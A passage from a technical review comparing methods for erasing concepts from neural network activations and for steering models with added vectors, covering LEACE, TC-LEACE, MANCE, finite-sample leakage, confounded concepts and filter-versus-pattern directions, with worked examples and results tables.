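| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 | 12 of 30 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
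| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

Matching covariances removes about half of what LEACE leaves, so much of the remaining nonlinear information in these models seems to be in the second moments. How much remains varies by concept. Avitan and colleagues report that linear erasers were already enough to remove sycophancy, whereas gender was the hardest concept to remove without harming its control. When harm to the control was limited to five points, MANCE++ reduced the recovery of gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none.

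Obliviator looks much weaker here than in its own paper, partly because Akbari and colleagues kept erasing until the concept was gone and then measured the damage, while Avitan and colleagues first set a limit on the damage. The second paper also reports inconsistent results for Obliviator. At the one-point limit, one table shows the method staying within the limit in all 39 settings, with 4.3 points of leakage, while another shows it doing so in only 13, with no leakage. In both tables, it reached chance in 13 settings.

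There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact ranking. For methods that work in steps, the researchers seem to have picked the best step using the test results, which favours methods with many steps to choose from. They also compared MANCE++ with a version that followed the full gradient, which left 6 to 10 points of leakage. That version used one step size for every activation, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from staying near ordinary activations and how much from adjusting the step size. The measurements also rely on one kind of probe, a small network with 128 hidden units, so a stronger probe might find more.

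Practical differences between these methods may matter as much as a difference of a few points in leakage. MANCE takes about eight minutes on a current data-centre chip, while LEACE takes seconds. Obliviator can return a vector of a different length from the original, so it is unsuitable for putting an edited activation back into the model.

### Does complete erasure destroy everything else?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that completely erasing a concept leaves nothing useful in the activation. They assume that the activation has finite variance and depends statistically on the concept, and they allow any edit, linear or not, whose output is independent of the concept. According to their theorem, the edit with the smallest mean squared change replaces every activation with the overall average.

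The running example contradicts this. LEACE's output, (0.8x₂, x₂), is independent of sentiment, and the mean squared change is 1.36. Replacing every activation with the average would give a mean squared change of 3, the total variance. The proof wrongly treats an edited activation that is independent of the label as constant within each class. Independence only requires it to have the same distribution in each class. The conclusion does hold if the concept determines the whole activation, but then the activation has no other information to preserve.

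When the classes differ in spread, a nonconstant edit can also change the activations less than replacing them all with their average. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, an eraser could replace each positive x with 1.2 and each negative x with −1.2. The output is independent of sentiment, and the mean squared change is about 1.07, compared with 2.5 for replacing every x with zero.

When a concept is correlated with something worth keeping, erasing the concept completely limits how accurately a classifier can predict the other property. Suppose again that 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses and everyone else is a surgeon, with equally many women and men. After complete erasure, any classifier must label the same share q of women and men as nurses. It therefore mislabels at least |0.8 − q| of the women and |0.2 − q| of the men. These two error rates add up to at least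 0.6, so its overall accuracy is at most 70%. Saillenfest and Lemberger note that Zhao and Gordon proved a trade-off of this kind in 2022.

Akbari and colleagues suggest that the trade-offs they measured reflect what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the world, since they shrank with more capable models. The correlation between the labels still sets a ceiling on accuracy after complete erasure, and a model that mixes gender with profession more than the labels require will fall below that ceiling.

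Complete erasure may also be unnecessary, since an edit arguably has to hide the concept only from whatever will read the activations. The toy network supports this in one case. When the Goodfire researchers removed the block above the projection, leaving only a linear readout, the network's accuracy fell to 0.50, even though a nonlinear probe still explained 93% of the erased feature's variance. They also prove, under idealised conditions, that a linear readout gains nothing from a product of this kind. Linear guardedness can therefore be enough for a linear classifier on the last layer.

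The argument is weaker in the middle of a network, where nonlinear layers process the activations. It fails for embeddings that an organisation shares with others, who can train any probe on them. For a frozen model, the remaining layers are known, so researchers can run them on the edited activations and check whether the output still changes with the concept.

If the aim is only to stop a model from using a concept, training can do this while leaving the concept readable. In the Waterbirds experiment, the researchers also tried penalising the classifier at block 9 for responding to the background direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was between 85.9% and 93.8%, higher than with any of the erasers at that block. The original direction still detected the background with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

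## How do small samples and correlated concepts distort the direction that gets removed?

Mean projection and LEACE hide a concept from linear probes only in the examples used to estimate the averages and covariances. On other text, the same edit can leave part of the concept behind or remove something else. Beamformers can fail for similar reasons. The engineer may have the source's pattern slightly wrong, or too few recordings to estimate the interference. An echo may arrive along with the voice, or a wide source, such as a choir, may not fit a single pattern.

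### Too few examples

Suppose a researcher estimates the mean difference δ from n labelled activations, a share p of them positive. Along an axis where the interference has variance v, the estimate's error has variance v/(np(1 − p)), so the error is largest where the interference is strongest. Fisher's filter C⁻¹δ divides the component along that axis by v, which changes the error's variance to 1/(v·np(1 − p)). The filter's error is therefore largest where the interference is weakest.

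Activations have many low-variance axes, and a given concept may not affect most of them. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 3 along one axis with variance 1, and there are 1,000 other axes with variance 0.01 that it doesn't affect. The ideal filter and the pattern both point along the first axis. With 1,000 examples, half of them positive, the estimated mean difference has a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with that axis. The estimated filter has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15, even if the researcher knows the covariance matrix C exactly. Two filters estimated from separate samples would be almost perpendicular.

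This problem is hard to detect from accuracy. The estimated filter still classifies about 89% of new examples correctly, compared with 93% for the ideal one, because its errors lie along axes where activations barely vary. But editing the model along this filter would move activations mostly in directions unrelated to the concept. Diagonal loading reduces these errors by replacing 1/v with 1/(v + ε). With ε = 1, the cosine rises from 0.15 to 0.99.

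In practice C is also an estimate, and with fewer examples than coordinates it has no inverse. Radar engineers have a rule for how much a filter loses to this estimation when the interference is Gaussian and the signal pattern is known. With n recordings of the interference from d sensors, the filter keeps on average (n + 2 − d)/(n + 1) of the ideal signal-to-noise ratio, so keeping half takes about 2d recordings. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, that is over 8,000 independent examples.

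The filter can be steadier than the mean difference. If one axis had a variance of 10,000, the error along it would be much larger than the concept's contribution to the mean difference, while the filter would give that axis little weight. Many language models have a few axes with very large variance, so the two methods have to be compared on real activations.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They let each model reason step by step, then copied single activations from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether copying it made that answer correct. For each of 25 tasks and three late layers, they trained five linear probes to predict the label, each with a different fifth of the questions left out.

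They then compared the least similar pair among the five versions of each probe. The median cosine between the probe's weights was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. It was 0.99 in both models for the mean difference and for the pattern recovered by multiplying the weights by the covariance. Based on median cosines, the recovered pattern and the mean difference were nearly the same vector, while the weights were 73 degrees from the pattern in Llama and 77 degrees in Qwen.

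These figures probably understate the instability, since any two versions of a probe share three quarters of their training questions. If the errors behaved like errors in an average, the cosine of 0.82 would fall to about 0.3 for probes with no training questions in common. The same calculation gives about 0.96 for the mean difference. These estimates are rough because Mehrafarin and Konstas also chose the ridge penalty separately for each version, which can by itself change the direction of the weights.

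Counting activations can overstate the amount of independent data. Each question supplied roughly 200 activations, but those from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, and most tasks had only 250 questions.

### What an eraser leaves on new examples

The mean difference is steadier, but it still contains some error, so the class averages of new examples will differ a little after erasure.

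He and colleagues estimate by how much. They work in whitened coordinates, where the interference has variance 1 in every direction, so each coordinate of the estimated mean difference has an error with variance 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser removes the estimated direction completely. What survives of the true difference is the part of the error perpendicular to that direction, with a squared length of about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)). If the concept is strong enough to stand out from the error, this doesn't depend on its strength. A score aligned with the surviving difference would, for Gaussian classes, reach an AUROC of

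Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p))))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 examples, half of them positive, this is about 0.65.

| Examples used to fit the eraser | 768 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.89 | above 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Rare concepts are harder to erase. If only 5% of the 10,000 examples are positive, the figure for 768 coordinates rises from 0.65 to 0.82.

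He and colleagues treat the formula as a rough upper limit, because an attacker isn't given the surviving direction and has to estimate it from other examples, with the same kind of error. By the same reasoning, an attacker who knows the covariance would reach about 0.61 instead of 0.65 with 10,000 new labelled examples, and about 0.55 with 1,000.

For an eraser fitted on roughly 93,000 images with 768 coordinates per image, and an attribute present in a fifth of the images, the formula gives a score of 0.56. Experiments with about that many images used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. Linear probes trained and tested on the fitting data always scored exactly 0.5, which is chance, but linear probes tested on new people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model. An audit of an eraser therefore needs examples that were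 not used to fit it, and a score slightly above chance on those examples may be sampling error.

### Tests with a known pattern

A stable direction can still be the wrong one. Checking it requires knowing how activations actually move when the concept changes. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) set up this check for image classifiers, applying Haufe's distinction between filters and patterns from brain research. Work on image models often represents a concept by a concept activation vector, usually the weights of a linear support vector machine. The paper proposed using the mean difference instead.

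Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and brightened hand X-rays, so they could run the same image through a network with and without the concept. A third, synthetic dataset of birds let them change a single part, such as the beak. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, the mean difference was closer to the true change than the support vector machine's weights were. The weights separated the two classes better, and they still recommend using the weights to detect whether a concept is present. However, the weights were sensitive to the penalty and the random seed, especially with little data.

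The mean difference helped more in some networks than in others. One experiment retrained classifiers with a penalty for responding to the timestamp, a misleading clue to melanoma. In VGG16, the mean difference cut the share of the classifier's evidence that came from the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while the best of four vectors taken from linear classifiers cut it only to 54%. In ResNet18, the mean difference raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73% but lowered it on clean images from 84% to 76%. No vector changed ResNet18's reliance on band-aids, which appear naturally in the skin photographs.

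When Pahde and colleagues corrected ResNet18 for brightness in the hand X-rays, the mean difference gave lower accuracy on brightened images than three of the four classifier vectors and tied with the fourth. They suggest that useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction, and they leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Concepts that occur together

An engineer who calculates a voice's pattern from geometry leaves out its echo. The echo is correlated with the voice, so a filter that minimises total power can use the echo to cancel the voice. When the pattern is estimated from labels instead, it includes too much, because the mean difference contains everything that tends to come with the label.

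Suppose positive sentiment moves an activation by (2, 0) and a long review differs from a short one by (1, 1), with the rest of the interference as in the running example. If 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones are long, the mean difference is

δ = (2, 0) + (0.8 − 0.2) × (1, 1) = (2.6, 0.6)

Projecting this vector out leaves a sentiment difference of about (0.10, −0.44) and a length difference of about (−0.17, 0.73). The first plus 0.6 times the second is zero, so the two differences cancel in this dataset. With different proportions of long reviews, they no longer cancel, and a refitted linear probe can detect sentiment again.

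| Long reviews among positive ones | Long reviews among negative ones | Accuracy of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (as in the eraser's data) | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 70% |

LEACE gives the same accuracies because it subtracts along the same vector. More examples wouldn't help either, because the error comes from the proportions in the data, not from chance.

One remedy is to estimate the direction from balanced examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* states that the covariance between activations and a concept points along the concept's pattern if the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples used for the estimate, even if it doesn't in the model's training data. In the Waterbirds experiment, the background matched the bird in every training image, so a mean difference from those images would have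 mixed the two. The researchers instead placed each of 64 other birds on both a land and a water background. Subtracting the activations within each pair cancels the bird's contribution, which removes the confounding and much of the sampling error.

The same study tested directions on either side of the mean difference. Each was the unit vector that maximises R²·V^γ, where R² is the squared correlation between the concept and the activations' projection onto the vector, V is the variance of that projection, and γ sets the weight on variance. Setting γ = 0 gives Fisher's filter, γ = 1 gives the mean difference, and increasing γ further moves the vector towards the direction of greatest variance. The researchers then trained classifiers on fixed activations, penalising reliance on each direction in turn, and measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

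Fisher's filter gave about 61% with a linear classifier and 63% with a nonlinear one, while the mean difference gave over 94% with both. Results were about equally good for γ between 1 and 2 and then declined. The researchers attribute the filter's low scores to the penalty acting on coordinates that vary little, so the classifier can still use the coordinates that carry most of the background information. That seems right, but too few examples may also have contributed. They estimated these directions from 512 images with 384 coordinates each, and by the radar rule, a filter estimated from that many examples keeps only about a quarter of its ideal signal-to-noise ratio. Fisher's filter might therefore compare better with more data.

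### Conditional erasure

Balanced examples are not always available, because nobody can photograph the same patient with and without a disease. If the correlated property has labels, a researcher can instead compare examples that share its value. He and colleagues start from a standard identity for the covariance between activations x and a concept z when there is also a task label:

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

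In the TC-LEACE paper's X-ray study, the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. The covariance between activations and tubes across all images is the sum of three terms. Two are the covariances within the collapsed-lung images and within the rest, each weighted by its group's share of the images. The third points along the difference in average activation between the two groups, and it is there only because tubes are more common with collapsed lungs. LEACE removes the whole sum as one direction. TC-LEACE, which conditions on whether the lung is collapsed, removes the two within-group covariances, at most two directions, and leaves the third term alone.

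The table gives AUROCs for one of the three image models, RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays. The last two rows show how well an attacker who knows the diagnosis can tell which patients have a tube.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

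LEACE hurt detection of collapsed lungs more in patients with a tube. In the original activations, these cases were easier to detect than those without a tube. After LEACE they were harder to detect, by 0.19 in AUROC, because the eraser subtracts part of the collapsed-lung signal from patients who seem to have a tube. As expected, linear probes refitted after SPLINCE scored within 0.01 of those refitted after LEACE.

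An older method that subtracts the overall mean difference according to each patient's true tube label did worse than no edit. It raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original activations. He and colleagues attribute this increase to the last term of the identity. The method also computes its edit from the true label, as oracle LEACE does, so it can add information about the label.

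Conditional erasure needs enough examples in every group, and few patients have a tube without a collapsed lung. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 such images. In that group, the linear attacker reached 0.651 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.608 after LEACE. The finite-sample formula gives about 0.98 for a group of this size and composition, so its value can be far above what a real attack achieves.

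The researchers also fitted both erasers on the same activations they later attacked, to separate sampling error from confounding. The linear attacker then scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnostic groups after TC-LEACE, about chance, but 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. More data would therefore remove most of the signal that linear probes can still find after TC-LEACE, but LEACE would still leave some of the concept within each group.

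TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends on a strong correlation between the two attributes. In the most strongly correlated third of 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between people who differed in the erased attribute. In the least correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

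### Confounders without labels

Often nobody has labelled the confounder. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove it using examples of other concepts. They subtract the mean of all the concepts' averages from the target concept's average activation. They then find directions in which activations for the target spread widely around that common mean but activations for the other concepts don't. These are the leading eigenvectors of the target's scatter matrix minus a multiple of the others' average scatter matrix. They project the difference in averages onto these directions to get the vector to add.

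They tested it by deliberately introducing a confounder. For ten concepts, they sorted the example prompts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They steered a model with vectors from each set, and another language model graded the resulting text for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction on a scale from 0 to 2.

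With the skewed examples, the plain difference of averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it was mostly a topic vector. Its score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction, and its score fell by 12%, to 0.543. Removing the known topic direction from the plain difference gave a score of 0.583, so the projection achieved most of the improvement that topic labels would have allowed.

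This is good evidence that other concepts can reveal a confounder, but only if the confounder varies among them. If a topic appeared only with the target concept, it would add to the target's scatter and not to the others', and the method would keep it. Estimating scatter matrices also requires many examples, as Xenos and colleagues acknowledge.

The test also covered only adding a vector. Removing the projected vector would leave the topic part of the mean difference in place, so the class averages in the skewed data would still differ, and a linear probe could guess the concept from the topic. That may be fine if the goal is to remove only the concept, but making the label unreadable in that dataset requires removing the full mean difference.

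### Concepts with more than one direction

Removing a single direction is not enough if the concept moves activations differently in different contexts. Suppose positive sentiment moves film reviews by (2, 0) and restaurant reviews by (0, 2), with equally many of each. The mean difference is (1, 1). Projecting it out leaves a difference of (1, −1) in film reviews and (−1, 1) in restaurant reviews. These cancel over the whole dataset, so a linear probe trained on both kinds performs at chance, but one trained only on film reviews can still use a difference 71% as large as the original.

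Each kind of review is positive equally often in this example, so correlation plays no part. He and colleagues prove in general that LEACE leaves a difference within at least one group whenever the two groups' own mean differences are nonzero and not parallel. Removing both differences solves the problem for linear probes, and TC-LEACE does this if the kind of review is used as the task label. Beamforming engineers similarly represent a wide source with several patterns and use a filter for each.

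Other concepts have several directions because they have several values. If a model represents the days of the week in a circle, the average activations for the seven days lie in a plane. A label that distinguishes only weekends from weekdays gives one direction in that plane, and removing it leaves the other. Given all seven labels and exact averages, LEACE would remove only the plane, but with estimated averages it would normally remove six dimensions, four of which are sampling error. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* points out that a curved representation like this can still be read linearly. Changing one day into another may need a nonlinear edit, though.

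Estimating a separate direction for each group also leaves fewer examples per direction. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, the finite-sample formula gives 0.65 for one direction estimated from all the reviews. If the reviews fall into ten equal groups and the eraser removes a separate direction for each, each direction is estimated from 1,000 reviews, and the formula gives 0.89 within a group.

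## Which direction changes the model's behaviour best when it is added?

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it needs only one direction. Erasing needs two, one to measure the concept and one to subtract. Steering succeeds if the model's behaviour changes as intended, whether or not a probe can find the concept afterwards.

### Adding the pattern and adding the filter

In the running example, the negative reviews average (−1, 0). Adding the pattern (2, 0) moves this average to (1, 0), the average of the positive reviews, and leaves the interference unchanged. The later layers should then respond as they would to a positive review, whichever directions they read. The main argument for steering with the mean difference is that it imitates a change that ordinary text produces in the model's activations.

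The edit raises the filter's output by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5. Adding the filter w = (0.5, −0.4) scaled to w/(w·w), or about (1.22, −0.98), produces the same rise. This vector is shorter than the pattern, with a length of 1.56 instead of 2, but it moves the average to (0.22, −0.98), where neither class is centred. It equals the pattern plus (−0.78, −0.98), a change in the interference that the filter doesn't detect. If the interference is mostly length, which increases along (1, 1), adding this vector also makes the review look about 0.9 standard deviations shorter, which will affect any later layer that uses length.

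### The gradient and the cost of side effects

The case against the pattern starts from the model's output. Let m be the quantity someone wants to raise, such as the log odds that the next word is positive, and let g be its gradient with respect to the activation h. For a small vector v,

m(h + v) ≈ m(h) + g·v

If the only limit is on the length of v, the best choice is parallel to g, regardless of the mean difference. If the later layers in the running example compute sentiment with the best filter, then g = (0.5, −0.4). A vector of length 1 along the filter then raises m by 0.64, while one along the pattern raises it by only 0.5.

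Length is a poor measure of harm, though, because some long vectors barely affect the model's predictions and some short ones disrupt them. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after the edit, which is zero when they are identical. Because zero is also its minimum, a small edit has no first-order effect on it, and

KL ≈ ½ vᵀFv

for some matrix F. Minimising this subject to g·v = ρ, where ρ is the wanted change in m, is the beamformer's problem with g in place of the pattern and F in place of the interference covariance. The solution is

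v = ρF⁻¹g / (gᵀF⁻¹g)

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and shows that F = JᵀHJ. J contains the derivatives of the model's last activation with respect to the edited one. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector whose dot product with the last activation is the word's score. H is the covariance of these vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives the words.

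The vector F⁻¹g points along the mean difference δ exactly when g is a multiple of Fδ. This is true if the output responds only to movement along δ and all directions are equally disruptive, or if the later layers use the best filter, so that g is a multiple of C⁻¹δ, and F is also a multiple of C⁻¹. In the second case, an edit is most disruptive along directions in which activations ordinarily vary least, which is one way to make the argument for the pattern precise. Training may push a model towards this case but doesn't guarantee it.

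The best vector to add depends heavily on F. Suppose again that g = (0.5, −0.4). If the model's other predictions depend only on x₂, moving along the pattern (1, 0) has no side effects, so the pattern is the best choice. If they depend only on x₁, the best vector is (0, −1), which raises m by changing x₂, a coordinate that sentiment never affects in real reviews.

Wang and colleagues tested F⁻¹g on three grammatical changes, such as "run" to "runs". They steered with each method until the target words' probabilities had changed by the same amount, and measured the KL divergence over all the other words. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's KL divergence to that of F⁻¹g, for early to late layers in GPT-2 Small and for early and middle layers in the other two models.

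| Added vector | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Plain gradient g | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

So accounting for side effects helps, but the mean difference isn't clearly worse than the plain gradient, and in about 30% of individual cases the mean difference did at least as well as F⁻¹g. F and g also have to be recomputed for each input, which takes a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, while the mean difference is computed only once. The tested concepts all concern the form of the next word, for which a gradient is easy to define, but it is harder to define m for a concept like honesty over a whole answer.

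### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had already related a measuring direction to a steering direction at the last layer. Write γ(y) for the vector of word y. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are then

h·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

so the difference between the two word vectors is the gradient of those log odds. If "woman" minus "man" and similar pairs point the same way, that shared direction measures gender for all of them.

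Park and colleagues derive the steering direction from contexts instead of words. They take the difference between the activations for prompts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Switching between these prompts should change only the probability of gendered words. They prove that adding this difference changes the odds for the target concept but not for any concept that can vary independently of it, such as whether the output is in English or French.

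"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" converts a concept's measuring direction into its steering direction by multiplying it by a matrix M. This matrix defines a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which the measuring directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. The paper sets M to the inverse covariance of the word vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counted equally.

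This has the form F⁻¹g. The matrix H in *FishBack* is the same covariance, but with words weighted by their current probabilities. The causal inner product therefore gives the direction with the smallest side effects when the model assigns every word the same probability. Real predictions usually concentrate on a few words, so the best direction for a particular prompt can be quite different.

If the matched prompts differ only in the concept, their mean difference is the steering direction by definition, so the theory predicts that it will be parallel to M times the measuring direction. This prediction depends on Park and colleagues' assumption that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Even then, their theorem leaves one free number per dimension, which they choose without a principled reason. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique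 of their evidence, reports that the expected perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Finding it is therefore weak support for the theory.

Length is also unreliable, because multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the last activations by its inverse transpose, changes lengths and angles but leaves every prediction the same. The plain gradient would then give a different edit of what is effectively the same model. The mean difference and F⁻¹g avoid this problem because they transform along with the activations.

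A later method, dual steering, replaces the fixed matrix with the geometry of the model's output probabilities. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proves that dual steering changes a target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible.

### Detection and steering on the same concepts

The first experimental comparisons were about truthfulness. According to Sadeghi and Becker, *The Geometry of Truth* and work by Li and colleagues, both from 2023, found that the mean difference can steer a model better than a trained probe's direction. Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads.

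Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, extended the comparison to 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples for each concept. They tested detection by measuring how well each vector distinguished text with the concept from text without it. They tested steering by adding the vector while the model answered unrelated instructions, and chose the strength separately for each concept and method. A language model graded the answers for concept, fluency and relevance, as in the test by Xenos and colleagues. The combined score, again from 0 to 2, is low if any of the three is low.

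| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference had more than twice the probe's steering score. Sampling error probably explains part of the gap, since a probe fitted on only 144 examples can detect a concept well even if its direction is mostly unrelated to that concept.

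A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without concept labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It already has separate vectors for detecting each feature (a filter) and for adding it (a pattern). Wu and colleagues first chose features whose existing descriptions matched the concepts. When they instead used concept labels to choose the features that detected the concepts best, detection improved greatly but the steering score fell slightly.

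The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The mean difference steered better than the other vectors, but the steering scores were low, and asking the model for the concept in a prompt worked much better than adding any vector.

### Between the filter and the mean difference

Comparing a probe with the mean difference leaves out every direction between them. It can also favour a direction that simply disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker address both problems. They use the family

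(C + εI)⁻¹δ

which is the path of diagonal loading from the filter to the pattern. They measure ε in multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate, so that settings are comparable across models. For each of 14 directions they find the strength that causes a fixed KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, and compare the steering effects at that strength.

The experiments edited the activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log odds of positive versus negative words.

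Detection worked best near ε = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, they were between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best with ε between 10τ and 316τ, much nearer the mean difference. When the researchers repeated the test at ten depths, the best direction for steering was nearer the mean difference than the best direction for detection in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In the exception, an early layer of LLaMA, the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all.

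It is less clear whether some intermediate direction steers the model better than the mean difference. The table gives steering effects relative to that of the mean difference, which is set to 1. The researchers chose the "best" direction on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept and model | ε = τ, original texts | Best, original texts | ε = τ, matched texts | Best, matched texts |
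|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

When Sadeghi and Becker estimated directions from the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference. But those directions came from the last token of a longer extract from each review, while steering acted after the words "the experience was". When they estimated the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. This fits the argument for adding the pattern, since a mean difference taken from other texts and positions may not be the pattern where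 it is added. However, the steering prompts were also shorter than the extracts, which may explain part of the change.

The large gain for truthfulness in Gemma has a different cause. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, so the other directions look better by comparison.

Sadeghi and Becker also predicted the steering curves by assuming that only the part of the added vector along δ changes the behaviour, which is equivalent to assuming that g is parallel to δ. The predicted effect of a direction is then its cosine with δ times the strength that the side-effect limit allows. At ε = τ, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along δ, which wasn't enough to make up for the low cosine. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, though,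 intermediate directions did better than predicted with the original texts, so some of the movement perpendicular to δ must also have helped.

Rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it gave the same ordering as the main result in all four cases where the rotation was strong enough to reach the side-effect limit. At the original layers, the ordering also held for limits from a quarter to four times the original.

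The researchers had too few examples to invert C, so their results concern regularised probes, and the low end of the family only approximates Fisher's filter. They measured side effects only on the next word of neutral text, and a direction could do more damage in a long answer. The steering effect is a change in likelihoods, which may be too small to change the model's answer.

In a separate test, they steered the models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, adding the mean difference led to abstentions on 44% in LLaMA, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma. The figures for the probe direction were 32%, 28% and 18%, so it was clearly worse only in LLaMA. In some runs, the best probe for this concept used heavier loading, up to 32τ, which brings it closer to the mean difference.

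Filters and patterns also transfer differently between models. If a matrix maps model A's activations to model B's, a steering vector can be multiplied by that matrix, like any other change in an activation. A probe from A has to be multiplied by the transpose of the map from B to A to give the same scores. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, while transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. The mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

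### Attention heads that push the wrong way

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found attention heads for which the mean difference detects a concept well but steers the model away from it when added. In one head of Qwen 2.5 14B, the mean difference detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but the more of it they added, the less often the model chose wealth-seeking answers.

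They searched three models and five concepts and selected three such heads for each combination, 45 in all. Such heads therefore exist in every combination tested, but the search doesn't show how common they are.

The argument for the pattern doesn't apply here, because adding a vector to one head's output isn't a natural change. Suppose two heads' outputs each rise by 1 when a text expresses the concept, and the model's answer depends on three times the first output minus the second. A real change in the concept then raises the answer by 3 − 1 = 2, but adding 1 to the second head's output alone lowers it by 1, even though that output is an excellent detector of the concept. It is unknown whether the real heads work this way, and Torop and colleagues treat their measurements as a diagnosis of the inversion, not an explanation.

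Their diagnosis uses later heads that also detect the concept. Steering an ordinary head moves the later heads' outputs towards what they would be if the concept were present, while steering an inverted head moves them the other way. The test needs no generated text, and the sign of the movement distinguished inverted from ordinary heads with 81% accuracy.

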